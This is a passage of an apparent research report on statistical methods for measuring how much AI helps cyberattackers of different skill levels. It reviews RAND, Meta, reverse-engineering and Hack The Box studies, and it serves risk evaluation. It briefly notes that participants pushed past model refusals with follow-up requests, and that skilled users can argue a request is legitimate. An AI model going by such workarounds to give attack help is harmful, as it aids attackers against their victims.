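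Looking for interactions after a disappointing main result is especially risky. If the AI made no difference to anyone, and researchers compared uplift between groups in ten independent ways, they would have a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

### How misplaced people dilute the difference

The sample sizes above assume that everyone is in the right tier. In the first section's example, one in five people in each of two equal tiers belonged in the other, so true uplifts of 20 and 0 points were measured as 16 (0.8 × 20) and 4 (0.2 × 20), and the difference shrank from 20 points to 12. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two tiers' misplaced shares, here 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, so it is zero if half of each tier is misplaced.

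Dilution also increases the required sample, because a smaller difference is harder to detect. If dilution shrinks the interaction to 0.6 times its size, the required sample is divided by 0.6², or 0.36, and rises from the 784 people in the earlier table to about 2,180.

When one tier is much smaller than the other, a fairly accurate test can still put many of the wrong people in it. Suppose a test misclassifies 10% of 80 true novices and 10% of 20 true experts. The expert tier then contains 18 experts and 8 novices, so 31% of it is misplaced, compared with 3% of the novice tier. A true difference of 20 points between novices and experts would appear as about 13.

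Misclassifying participants can distort ratios even more. In the earlier example, AI quadrupled novices' success rate from 5% to 20%. If one in five people in the novice tier is really an expert, the tier's rates become 16% and 32%, so AI appears only to double the success rate. A few experts raise the rate without AI so much because hardly anyone else in the tier succeeds without it.

If researchers know how many people their test misplaces, for example from retesting a sample under supervision, they can correct the estimate by dividing it by the dilution factor. In the first example, this gives 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. The correction also divides the standard error by 0.6, so it removes the bias without making the result more certain.

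The calculation assumes that misplaced people are typical of the tier they belong in. In practice, most will be close to the cut-off, where novices and experts differ least, so the dilution may be milder. The exception is people who used AI to get their score, who can be complete beginners with the records of experts.

### Task difficulty can reverse the pattern

Misplacing participants usually hides a real difference between tiers, but floor and ceiling effects can make AI's benefit look different across tiers when it is the same. Suppose AI raises everyone's ability by exactly one unit on the Rasch scale, with novices starting at −1.5 and experts at 1.5. The table shows their success rates on an easy task (difficulty −2) and a hard one (difficulty 2).

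| Task | Novices | Novice uplift | Experts | Expert uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62% → 82% | 20 points | 97% → 99% | 2 points |
| Hard | 3% → 8% | 5 points | 38% → 62% | 24 points |

Researchers who used only the easy task would report that AI narrows the skill gap, while those who used only the hard task would report that AI widens it. Both would be correct for their own task if the gap is measured in percentage points, but neither result would show that the AI suited one kind of user better, because it added the same ability to everyone.

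The odds ratio is 2.72 in all four cases, so analysing odds solves the problem, but only in theory. With 50 novices in each arm, the hard task would produce one or two solves without AI and about four with it, which is far too few to estimate an odds ratio.

The better remedy is to include tasks of several difficulties and report the uplift on each. Scoring partial progress also helps. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, so few people completed the workflow that the completion rates were not very informative, but an analysis of intermediate steps suggested that AI had helped people get further. The harder attack chains in Aguirre and colleagues' trial had the same floor effect. Piloting the tasks with people from each tier, without AI, would catch most such problems before the trial.

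### Tiers based on the trial's own results

If researchers have no earlier measure of skill and call the people who did best in the trial "experts", the skill tiers will partly reflect who had the AI, because AI access affects how well people do.

Suppose each arm has 50 novices and 50 experts. Without AI, every novice solves two challenges and every expert solves eight. AI raises half of the novices to eight and helps nobody else, so the true average uplift is three challenges for novices and zero for experts. The researchers then put everyone who solved at least five challenges in the expert tier.

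| Tier by trial result | Control arm | AI arm | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Novices" (under 5) | 50 people, average 2 | 25 people, average 2 | 0 |
| "Experts" (5 or more) | 50 people, average 8 | 75 people, average 8 | 0 |

The AI's whole benefit was to move 25 people from one tier to the other, so it doesn't show up in the results for either tier. The only sign of it is the uneven number of people in each group.

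Researchers can also rank people separately within each arm and compare, for example, the top half of each. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* uses a version of this method, comparing AI and human teams by their ranking in the competition itself. This method can misstate the uplift for each skill group if AI changes who ranks highest. Suppose half of each arm are novices, and AI raises them from two solves to nine while experts stay at eight. The top half of the AI arm is then all novices, and it beats the control arm's top half by one solve. The bottom half is all experts, and it beats the control arm's bottom half by six. The true uplift was seven for novices and zero for experts.

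In a randomized trial, this second comparison shows how AI changes the spread of results, including how well the best performers do, but not whom the AI helped. The change among the best performers may be what a government wants to know if it is worried about the worst attack anyone could mount.

The remedy is to define tiers only by what researchers knew before they assigned anyone to an arm. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)*, a protocol for reviewing medical trials, includes this check. Reviewers following it also record whether researchers named the subgroup and the expected direction of the effect in advance, and whether they stratified by that subgroup. Readers of an AI trial can check the same things.

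### Predicted skill and overfitting

A version of this problem arises when researchers have background information but no skill test. They use the control arm to build a model that takes people's age, job, certificates and so on and predicts their success without AI. Then they apply the model to both arms, and call people with low predictions "novices" and those with high predictions "experts". The problem is easy to miss because all the background information predates the trial.

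The flaw is that the model was built from the control participants' own results. With many background questions and few people, it partly fits chance differences in those results. Control participants who happened to fail get predictions that are too low, and those who happened to succeed get predictions that are too high. This doesn't happen in the AI arm, because the model was built without its results.

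As an extreme case, suppose everyone has a 50% chance of success and the AI is useless. Suppose also that the form has so many questions that the model reproduces each control participant's result exactly. Then all the control participants in the "novice" tier failed, and all those in the "expert" tier succeeded. People in the AI arm succeed half the time in both tiers, so the AI appears to raise novices' success rate by 50 percentage points and lower experts' by the same amount.

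Ordinary overfitting causes the same error on a smaller scale. With 50 control participants and ten questions unrelated to hacking, a linear regression will still appear to explain about 20% of the variation in results. Splitting participants at the median prediction would then produce a false uplift of about 18 points for "novices" and a false loss of about 18 points for "experts". The error consistently tends to make AI appear to narrow the skill gap, which many people expect it to do.

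Abadie, Chingos and West studied this bias, which they call endogenous stratification, and tested two remedies in simulations. A post on the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog summarises them. In the leave-one-out method, researchers predict each control participant's result with a model built from the other control participants. In repeated split-sample estimation, they randomly divide the control arm in two, build the model on one half, and use only the other half to estimate uplift. They repeat this with many splits and average the results. Both methods did better than the naive one, and repeated splitting seemed to do best.

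Neither method makes a weak model accurate. If a control arm has 50 people, each split leaves about 25 to build the model, which is very few even for a handful of questions. A supervised pre-test or a prediction model from an earlier trial avoids the problem.

### Comparing only those who finish

Researchers often report how quickly participants solved a task, but only those who solved it have a solving time. AI can change who finishes, so the finishers in the two arms may be different kinds of people even if the arms were balanced at the start.

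Suppose each arm has 100 novices and a time limit of 120 minutes. In the control arm, 20 people finish, taking 60 minutes each. In the AI arm, the 20 comparable people finish in 40 minutes, and 20 weaker people who would otherwise have failed finish in 100. Finishers' average time is 60 minutes without AI and 70 with it. AI therefore appears to slow novices down, even though it made the stronger ones faster and let 20 more people finish.

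Most experts would finish in either arm, so comparing their times would be nearly fair. The trial could then suggest that AI speeds up experts but not novices, simply because it helped more novices finish. It could also overstate the speedup if control participants finish only by persisting for hours, while those in the AI arm either succeed quickly or give up. Aguirre and colleagues and Hack The Box both compared speeds only among people or teams who solved the task, so either bias could affect their results.

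One remedy is to keep everyone in the analysis and count anyone who didn't finish as having taken the full 120 minutes. The average is then 108 minutes without AI and 100 with it, so the AI saves an average of eight minutes per person. This figure depends on the time limit, so researchers should state the limit. They can also plot the share of each arm that has finished by each minute. In the example, nobody in the control arm has finished after 45 minutes, compared with 20% of the AI arm. After 110 minutes, 20% of the control arm and 40% of the AI arm have finished.

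Standard methods for analysing completion times treat a participant who quits after 30 minutes as if they might have done as well as those who stayed. That is reasonable if their internet connection failed, but not if they gave up because they were stuck. Researchers should count participants who gave up as not having finished by the time limit.

None of this measures how much time AI saves people who would have finished either way, which was 20 minutes in the example. In a real trial, nobody can tell which of the AI arm's 40 finishers would have finished without AI. A crossover trial comes closer, because researchers see whether the same person finishes in both conditions, though on different tasks.

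### Using the full skill score

Researchers don't have to use tiers at all. In the interaction model, S can be a pre-test score instead of a label, and d is then the change in uplift for each extra point. If participants take a 15-challenge pre-test and the results are b = 30 and d = −2, the estimated uplift is:

uplift = 30 − 2 × number of pre-test solves

Someone with no solves gains 30 points, someone with ten gains 10, and someone with all 15 gains nothing. Here b is the uplift for people with a score of zero, who may be rare. Researchers can first subtract the average score from each person's score, so that b becomes the uplift for a participant with an average score.

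Using the full score also requires fewer participants. A median split keeps only about 64% of the information in a bell-shaped score, as the previous section showed, so a trial that needs 784 people with two tiers would need about 500 with the full score if uplift changes steadily with skill. Measurement error in the score still flattens the estimated slope of uplift against skill, in effect multiplying it by the score's reliability.

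A straight line can miss the real pattern. People in the middle might gain the most because they know enough to use the AI's suggestions but not enough to manage without them. If people with low and high scores gained 5 points and those in between gained 30, both a straight line and a median split could show no interaction. Flexible curves can reveal such a pattern, but the more flexible the curve, the more people it takes to estimate it well. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* cites simulations by Royston and Sauerbrei of 21 methods for studying how a treatment effect varies with a continuous measure.

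Researchers can also get biased or even entirely false interactions when a model's assumptions don't fit the outcome (Domingue et al., 2022). For example, a straight-line model can predict success rates below 0% or above 100%. Logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds, usually fits a yes-or-no outcome better. But its interaction coefficient describes odds, so researchers who care about the number of successful attacks should convert the fitted curves back into percentages. They can then report the uplift at a few scores, such as 2, 7 and 12 solves, with a confidence interval for each. The interval at 12 solves is not very reliable if only three participants scored that high.

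### Partial pooling

Tiers are still useful when they correspond to groups that policymakers care about, such as students, junior testers and senior testers. The difficulty is that some groups will be small. Estimating each group's uplift separately gives wild results for the small ones, while using a single average for everybody ignores real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise, in which researchers move each group's estimate towards the overall average, and move the least certain estimates furthest:

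pooled estimate = w × group's own estimate + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true uplift across groups. The less the groups differ, the smaller τ is, and the more the model pulls each group's estimate away from its own data and toward the other groups' estimates.

Suppose a trial finds an uplift of 20 points among 100 novices, with a standard error of 10, and −5 points among 25 experts, with a standard error of 20. The overall average is 15 points. The result depends on how much researchers expect the tiers to differ:

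| Assumed τ | Novices | Experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 20 points | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| No pooling | 20 | −5 | 25 |

The 25-point difference has a standard error of 22, so much of it could easily be chance. The pooled estimates reflect this, whereas the unpooled estimates might lead readers to conclude that AI makes experts worse. In a Bayesian analysis, researchers combine such an assumption about τ (a prior) with the data and can report the probability that novices gained more. With τ = 10, this probability is about 72% if they treat the overall average as known. That is more informative than "not significant", but it is weak evidence on which to base a policy.

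Partial pooling doesn't remove the need for participants. Gelman points out that the 16-times rule doesn't generally apply to Bayesian estimates, but this is because they answer a different question from a significance test. Researchers who use partial pooling accept some bias towards the average to avoid extreme errors.

The choice of τ matters, but a two-tier trial can't determine it, because two groups give almost no information about how much groups vary in general. Researchers can estimate τ from earlier trials, or from the trial itself if it has many tasks and several tiers. If they have neither, they should choose a range of plausible values before seeing the results and report the estimates for each, as in the table.

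## What studies have found about novices and experts

The main evidence on whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts comes from three experiments and a competition. RAND randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. Meta and a team of university researchers each had every participant work both with and without AI. In Hack The Box's NeuroGrid competition, teams chose whether to use AI. All four results look as if AI narrowed the gap, but each could have another cause, such as chance, practice, or differences between the people who chose AI and those who didn't.

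### The RAND trial

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers less skilled than professional hackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people tasks in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This group used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the attacks themselves.

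The trial had two tiers, novices and technical participants. Sperisen and colleagues describe the technical tier as a mixed group that included some people with a cybersecurity background. The results therefore don't show how much AI would help an experienced penetration tester.

On the easiest of the three attack chains, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains with or without AI, even with eight hours to work on them, so results on those chains could hardly differ between the skill tiers. Aguirre and colleagues report that the uplift in completing chains was generally not statistically significant, and they describe the larger gain among novices as limited evidence of skill levelling.

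The two uplifts differ by 13 points. RAND's summary of the trial doesn't give the number of people in each tier or how many attempted each chain, so the table shows how uncertain the difference would be under three sets of assumed sample sizes. In each case, half of every tier has AI and individual results have a standard deviation of 50 points, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome.

| Assumed participants on the easiest chain | Standard error | 95% confidence interval for the difference |
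|---|---|---|
| All 157, in two equal tiers | 16 points | −18 to 44 points |
| All 157, with 110 novices and 47 technical participants | 17 points | −21 to 47 points |
| A third of the 157, in two equal tiers | 28 points | −41 to 67 points |

Even in the first row, the results are compatible with AI helping novices far more than technical participants, or somewhat less. These intervals are too wide if very few people completed the chain, because results vary less when nearly everybody fails. For the same uplifts, the estimate would be most precise if nobody had succeeded without AI, so that novices went from 0% to 18% and technical participants from 0% to 5%. Even then, with tiers of equal size, the standard error would be about 7 points and the p-value about 0.07. Under the first row's assumptions, a trial would need about 1,860 people, nearly 12 times as many as RAND had, for an 80% chance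 of detecting a true difference of 13 points.

The trial also found that, among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't statistically significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed, so the people who finished with AI may have been different kinds of people from those who finished without it. The estimates could also be very imprecise. If ten people finished in each of the four groups, and individual times typically differed from the average by a factor of two, the novices' speed-up could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.7 times that of technical participants.

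AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. If that is right, AI could increase the number of people who attempt attacks even if it adds little to their chance of completing one.

But success rates on later steps can also understate how much AI helps, because some weaker participants reach those steps only with AI. Suppose each arm has 100 novices. Without AI, 20 pass the first step and 10 of them pass the second. With AI, the same 20 pass the first step, along with 30 weaker participants. If 60% of the stronger group and 30% of the weaker group then pass the second step, 21 of the 50 succeed. AI appears to have lowered the success rate on the second step from 50% to 42%, even though more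 than twice as many people passed it. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the success rate at every step as a share of everyone who started the chain.

The models' safeguards also reduced the help participants received. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Attackers who use a model without such safeguards might gain more. Refusals may also affect the tiers differently, because someone who knows about security can more easily explain why a request is legitimate.

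### Reverse engineering with and without AI

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), a study of reverse engineering, found a clearer gain for novices. Its participants were 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts, who each analysed two programs, one with AI and one without. The researchers randomised the order of the programs and which one came with AI, so practice and fatigue should not have favoured either condition, whereas they could have in Meta's study.

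One program, called RPC, imitated a server that lets an administrator read a secret file. The other, called Secrets, was an encrypted file manager with a flaw in how it created its keys. Participants could read the code in IDA Pro, a standard reverse engineering tool, but couldn't run it. They had to explain in writing how an attacker could get the flag. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and agreed on 98% of the individual points. The "rate of understanding" was the score divided by the minutes spent.

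The AI could summarise functions, suggest meaningful names for them, identify well-known algorithms, look for vulnerabilities and answer questions in a chat. Participants chose from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generation, which were much weaker than those available by the end of 2026.

With AI, novices' average rate of understanding rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, an increase of about 98% based on the unrounded rates (p = 0.03). Experts' average rate rose slightly, but not significantly. Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between novices with AI and experts, and concluded that AI narrows the expertise gap.

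### Were the experts really experts?

Basque and colleagues did more than many researchers to check their skill labels. The self-described experts reported an average of six years of reverse engineering experience, compared with two years for the novices. These answers were consistent with the labels, but they were also self-reported, so the researchers therefore compared how well the groups did without AI. Experts scored 4.79 on average and novices 3.12, and experts earned 0.08 points per minute compared with 0.06 for novices. Both differences were significant (p = 0.001).

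These averages probably include sessions with AI, however. The paper also gives each group's average score on each program, combining sessions with and without AI. Experts scored 5.38 on RPC and 4.21 on Secrets, and novices scored 3.79 and 2.46. Allowing for rounding, averaging the two programs gives 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices, the same scores the paper reports as "without AI". If those scores did exclude sessions with AI, then AI must have left both groups' averages unchanged to two decimal places, which is unlikely.

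This would also explain why the paper gives two rates for novices without AI, 0.06 in the check of the labels and 0.04 in the main result. If their rate without AI were 0.06, a rise to 0.07 would be a gain of about 17%, not 98%. If 0.06 is instead the average over all sessions, the main result holds. The case for the labels would also be stronger than the published check suggests, because novices without AI would have worked at only about half the experts' rate.

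The two groups' scores still overlapped, with a reported effect size of 0.56. Judging from the p-value, this appears to be Cliff's delta, which measures how often a member of one group scores higher than a member of the other. If so, a random expert would outscore a random novice about 78% of the time, counting ties as half. Some of the cases where novices outscored experts must be due to luck on a single task, but others may be due to people misjudging their own level.

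The "novices" also had some experience. The researchers recruited mainly through personal and professional connections, looking for people who had already used AI for reverse engineering, including students from malware analysis courses. Many of them could have been placed in the technical tier of the RAND trial. The results therefore show how AI helps people with some training, and it might help less for someone who has never reverse engineered a program.

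### How far novices caught up

With AI, novices reached expert level on average, but not across the whole group. Basque and colleagues compared the ten people who had the highest rates of understanding with AI to the ten who had the lowest. The top ten included five novices and five experts, as one would expect if the groups were equal, but nine of the bottom ten were novices. If AI had made the groups equal, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time.

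A few very fast novices seem to have raised the average substantially. The top ten averaged 0.17 points per minute. If the five novices among them matched that average, they contributed about half of the novices' combined rate, and the other 19 averaged about 0.04, the same as all novices without AI. AI may still have helped more than five people, because removing the fastest novices from the sessions without AI would lower that average too. But the doubling may describe a minority of novices better than the typical one.

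The evidence that novices gained more than experts is also weaker than the separate results suggest, because a significant gain in one group and no significant gain in the other doesn't show that the gains differed. If experts had gained nothing, and their results varied as much as the novices' did, the p-value for the difference in gains would be about 0.12. The researchers compared sessions with and without AI as if different people had completed them. A paired analysis of each person's two results might have given a more precise answer.

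A higher rate of understanding doesn't necessarily make an attack more likely to succeed. Someone who earns 2 points in 10 minutes has a rate of 0.2 points per minute, while someone who works out the whole attack and earns 8 points in 80 minutes has a rate of 0.1. The first person may have stopped after identifying an encryption algorithm, and only the second could steal the secret file. A trial concerned with attacks should also report how many people found a complete solution.

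### Why experts gained little from AI

With AI, experts were more than twice as fast on four functions that implemented well-known algorithms, such as a standard way of encoding data as text. But they took at least three times as long on two functions with custom code. They may have chosen to spend the time they saved on the harder code, or the AI's explanations of that code may have confused them.

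The AI also suggested vulnerabilities that didn't exist. Three participants reported one of these, a memory error in RPC, and spent more than three times as long as average on the functions involved. Across both groups, the more often people asked the AI to find vulnerabilities, the lower they tended to score. This doesn't prove that the feature lowered scores, because people who were already stuck may have been more likely to use it.

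These errors were less common than one summary of the study suggests. EURECOM, one of the institutions that carried out the research, writes that AI suggestions led participants to pursue false ideas in about 20% of sessions. In the paper, 20 of the 96 explanations contained a misunderstanding, but half of those came from people working without AI. Only the three invented memory errors can be clearly traced to AI.

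### Meta's earlier study

Meta's 2024 study found a similar pattern with an older model, Llama 3 405B. The 31 experts worked in offensive security, while the 31 novices had technical backgrounds but were not security experts. Meta measured success by how many phases of an attack participants completed, from exploring the network to gaining administrator rights.

According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, novices completed 22% more phases with AI and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with AI and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice completed every phase in the hour with AI or the hour without it. Novices saved time mainly on phases that wouldn't have taken them much longer without AI.

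Because the hour with AI always came second, practice could have produced this pattern even if the AI didn't help. Novices had more to learn from the first hour than experts, so they would probably have improved more anyway. Meta's researchers also mention that some participants were short of time in the second hour because the session ran into their meetings, and that some waited for the AI to finish long answers because they didn't want to interrupt it in front of observers. These factors could have hidden a benefit from the AI.

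The study is now mostly of historical interest. It shows that one chatbot from 2024 made no large difference to people who already had a search engine, but the study was too small, and its results too easily affected by practice, to show who benefited more.

### The NeuroGrid competition

Hack The Box's NeuroGrid competition had far more participants than any of these experiments. It ran for 72 hours in November 2025 and had 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. Of the teams that attempted at least one challenge, 120 used AI agents under human supervision and 958 were human-only. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that the AI teams' overall solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams, and that the advantage was smaller among higher-ranked teams.

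| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human teams' |
|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times |

Hack The Box treats the figure for all teams as evidence about early-career staff, the top 25% as mid-career and the top 5% as elite. But it divided teams by their placing in NeuroGrid, not by experience or any earlier test. The groups also overlap, because "all active teams" includes the elite teams. The 3.2 for all teams is therefore not an estimate for beginners.

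A bigger problem is that teams chose whether to use AI. To enter an agent, a team had to connect it to the competition platform and supervise it, and people who can do that are probably more skilled or more committed than average. This difference could produce both the overall advantage and its decline towards the top, even if the AI didn't help.

Suppose skilled teams solve 25% of the challenges and other teams solve 5%, whether or not they use AI. If 70% of the AI teams but only 30% of the human teams are skilled, the AI teams will solve 19% of the challenges on average and the human teams 11%, so the AI teams will appear 1.7 times as good. In the top 5% of each group, however, every team is skilled, so the advantage disappears. Readers could easily conclude that AI helps weaker teams more, even though it had no effect on either kind of team.

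AI probably did help in NeuroGrid, since a 3.2-fold advantage would be hard to explain by selection alone. But the results can't show how much of the advantage came from AI or how AI's contribution varied with skill. Some human-only teams may also have used chatbots without saying so, which would make AI look less useful than it was.

### Different ways to calculate the AI advantage

The size of the advantage also depends heavily on how one calculates it. Hack The Box divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge, then averaged the 36 ratios. This gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly any human team solved. For example, suppose 60% of AI teams and 40% of human teams solve one challenge, and 5% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solve another. The ratios are 1.5 and 5, which average 3.25, but the AI teams' average solve rate is only about 1.6 times the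 human teams' (32.5% against 20.5%).

About 73% of active AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human teams. Among the teams that did, AI teams solved an average of 27% of the challenges and human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Including the teams that solved nothing lowers the averages to about 20% and 7%, a ratio of 2.7. Much of the AI teams' overall advantage therefore comes from human teams that tried something but solved nothing. Some of them may have been beginners whom AI could have helped, but others may have looked at one challenge and left.

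Measuring the AI teams' advantage in percentage points instead of as a ratio can reverse the pattern. On "Very Easy" challenges, AI teams solved 42.6% and human teams 19.1%, and on "Easy" ones they solved 20.1% and 5.9%. From "Very Easy" to "Easy", the ratio rises from 2.2 to 3.4, but the difference falls from 23.5 points to 14.2. Similarly, the advantage in points could have grown towards the top of the ranking while the ratio fell. The maximum possible ratio also falls as human teams solve more challenges. If elite human teams already solve 60%, an AI team can solve at most 1.67 times as many.

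The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. This is only weak evidence that top experts do better without AI, because there were eight times as many human teams. If AI made no difference and all the teams were equally good, a human team would still come first 89% of the time.

### Why some reports said AI hindered beginners

In March 2026, SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* drew the opposite conclusion about novices from the same competition, reporting that less skilled teams had weaker outcomes with AI. The claim came from a press release in which Hack The Box said that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Hack The Box also said in the release that AI could help lower-ranked teams solve meaningfully more challenges.

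Both statements can be true because the solve rate covers every active team, while Hack The Box measured speed only among teams that solved a given challenge. As in the earlier example of novices' finishing times, AI can make weaker teams look slower by helping more of them finish. A slow solve is better than no solve for most purposes, so the 12.5% figure doesn't show that AI made beginners worse at hacking.

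The word "rookies" is also misleading, because "lower-performing" describes a team's result, not its experience. An experienced team whose agent kept repeating the same failed attack would have been slow and placed low. The comparison is therefore partly circular, because teams that AI slowed down were more likely to be classed as lower-performing, and their slowness then counts as evidence about people with little skill.

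Accounts of the competition also disagree about speed across all teams that solved challenges. Hack The Box's briefing says that AI teams were 43% faster, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were marginally slower on average. The briefing uses median times, so a few very slow AI teams may have raised the mean without affecting the median much, but neither account gives enough detail to confirm this.

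In each account, the fastest AI teams were much faster than the fastest human teams. In the top 5%, AI teams completed challenges about 4.1 times as fast as human teams, and in the top 10%, 2.9 times as fast. By this measure, AI seems to widen the gap between strong and weak teams. But if Hack The Box ranked AI and human teams separately, the top 5% of AI teams would be only six teams, so a few unusually good agents could account for most of the difference.

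### Who brings AI to a competition

In Hack The Box's 2026 contest for corporate security teams, the stronger teams were more likely to use AI agents. Based on the earlier counts, 68% of the top 25 teams had registered agents, compared with 21% of those ranked 26th to 100th. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, points out that the teams that brought agents were those that least needed help. Agent accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags, though people may have submitted some flags that agents had found.

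Hack The Box acknowledges this doesn't prove that agents caused the high placings. The number of solves also no longer separates the strongest teams, because 15 completed every challenge, up from two in 2024. The organisers had changed the challenges in the meantime, so AI may not be the only reason for the increase.

But the contest does suggest that how many people use AI matters as well as how much it helps them. Suppose AI adds 20 points to novices' success rate and 10 points to experts', but only 10% of novices use it, compared with 70% of experts. Novices' average success rate would rise by 2 points and experts' by 7. A randomized trial would correctly find that AI access narrows the skill gap, even though the gap outside the trial would widen. To predict attacks, a government therefore needs to know who is using AI, which it can't learn from a trial that gives participants AI.

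### Where the studies agree

The table lists the main results. The scales in the last two columns differ between studies, so the figures show only which group gained more in each study.

| Study | How it defined skill | Task | AI system | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND trial | Novice and technical tiers | Easiest of three attack chains | Chatbots from 2025 | +18 points | +5 points |
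| Reverse engineering | Self-rating, with a check on performance | Explaining how to attack two programs | Assistant built into IDA Pro, with 2024 models | 98% higher rate of understanding | No significant change |
| Meta study | Offensive security experts and technical non-experts | Phases of an attack on a practice machine | Llama 3 405B chatbot | 22% more phases | 6% fewer phases |
| NeuroGrid | Placing in the same event | 36 CTF challenges | Agents chosen by the teams | 3.2 times the solve rate (all teams) | 1.69 times the solve rate (top 5%) |

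The three experiments all point towards larger gains for less skilled people, which is some evidence for skill levelling, but not strong evidence. If AI helped both groups equally, three experiments would all favour the same group a quarter of the time by chance. Practice could explain Meta's result, and the differences between groups in the other two experiments are uncertain. NeuroGrid adds little evidence, because its pattern could come from the kinds of teams that chose AI.

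AI also helped with similar kinds of work across the experiments. In the RAND trial, novices gained most on the first questions. In the reverse engineering study, experts were faster on well-known algorithms and slower on custom code. In Meta's study, novices sped up on phases that were already fairly quick. These results fit a simple explanation: chatbots from 2024 and 2025 may have supplied standard knowledge that experts already had, but been less able to help with the harder and less familiar parts of an attack. If so, novices would gain more than experts at the start of a task, and neither group would gain much at the end.

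The same explanation implies that the pattern could change once AI can also do the harder parts. RAND later gave its challenges to an AI agent, which solved all of them, including those that almost no one with a chatbot had solved. The uplifts in the table are therefore poor estimates of what a novice or an expert could gain from AI in late 2026.

The studies' results differ most on whether AI can bring novices up to expert level. AI did this on average in the reverse engineering study, but none of Meta's novices completed an attack, and nearly all of RAND's participants failed the harder attack chains. Much of this difference is probably because the studies measured different outcomes. Participants in the reverse engineering study could earn points for partial understanding, while an attack chain requires every step to work. AI that helps with half of the steps can greatly improve a partial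 score and still leave the completion rate close to zero.

The labels also cover different ranges of skill in different studies. An analyst with two years of reverse engineering experience might be a "novice" in the study by Basque and colleagues and a "technical participant" in the RAND trial. The 5-point uplift for RAND's upper tier and the 98% gain for Basque's lower tier could therefore come from people with fairly similar skills doing different tasks. Without a common skill test, nobody can place the four studies on one scale and find the skill level at which the benefit of AI begins to shrink.

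## Skill with AI tools as a second baseline measure

The skill tiers described so far depend on how well people hack without AI. People in the AI arm also need AI proficiency, the skill of getting useful work out of the AI. This includes writing clear instructions, supplying facts the model lacks, checking its output and noticing when an agent is stuck. People can have either skill without the other. For example, a penetration tester with ten years' experience may never have used an AI agent.

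In this hypothetical example, success rates without AI depend only on hacking skill, but the uplift also depends on AI proficiency:

| | Low AI proficiency | High AI proficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Novice hackers | 10% → 20% (+10 points) | 10% → 50% (+40 points) |
| Expert hackers | 60% → 65% (+5 points) | 60% → 85% (+25 points) |

At either level of AI proficiency, novices gain more than experts. But a trial that records only hacking skill could find almost anything, depending on whom it recruits:

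| Who has high AI proficiency | Novice uplift | Expert uplift | Apparent effect on the skill gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each tier | 25 points | 15 points | Narrows by 10 points |
| 80% of novices, 20% of experts | 34 points | 9 points | Narrows by 25 points |
| 20% of novices, 80% of experts | 16 points | 21 points | Widens by 5 points |

A trial that recruits students as novices and older professionals as experts could easily resemble the second row. Random assignment doesn't correct this imbalance, which is between the tiers rather than the arms.

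There is some evidence that solving problems alone and solving them with an AI are separate abilities. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes work by Riedl and Weidmann, who estimated both in the same people. A model with two separate abilities fitted the data clearly better than a model with one. The two can still be correlated, and the problems weren't hacking tasks, so a trial would have to check how far the abilities overlap among its own participants.

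### What practitioners recommend

AI proficiency was a prominent concern among the 16 practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025. One practitioner at an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Another pointed out that repeating a study with the same people six months later could give a different result because they had become more familiar with the tools. A trial's uplift estimate can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same.

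The practitioners suggested four remedies: screening people for AI proficiency, stratifying on prior experience, training everyone first, and adjusting for proficiency in the analysis.

Screening makes the group more uniform, but the results then apply only to people who passed. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of AI help with fixing software vulnerabilities, freelance developers work through two training scenarios, and the researchers exclude anyone who passes neither. In a trial with separate arms, researchers should train and screen participants before assigning them to an arm.

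Stratifying on both hacking skill and AI proficiency takes four groups, which is manageable in all but the smallest trials. Comparing uplift across the four groups takes far more participants. To test whether AI narrows the skill gap more among proficient AI users, researchers have to compare eight groups of N/8 people, since each of the four is split between two arms. The standard error is 8σ/√N, four times that of the average uplift. If a trial needs 196 people to detect an average uplift of 20 points, it needs 3,136 to detect a 20-point difference in how much AI narrows the gap. Most trials can therefore balance AI proficiency but are too small to measure well how it interacts with hacking skill.

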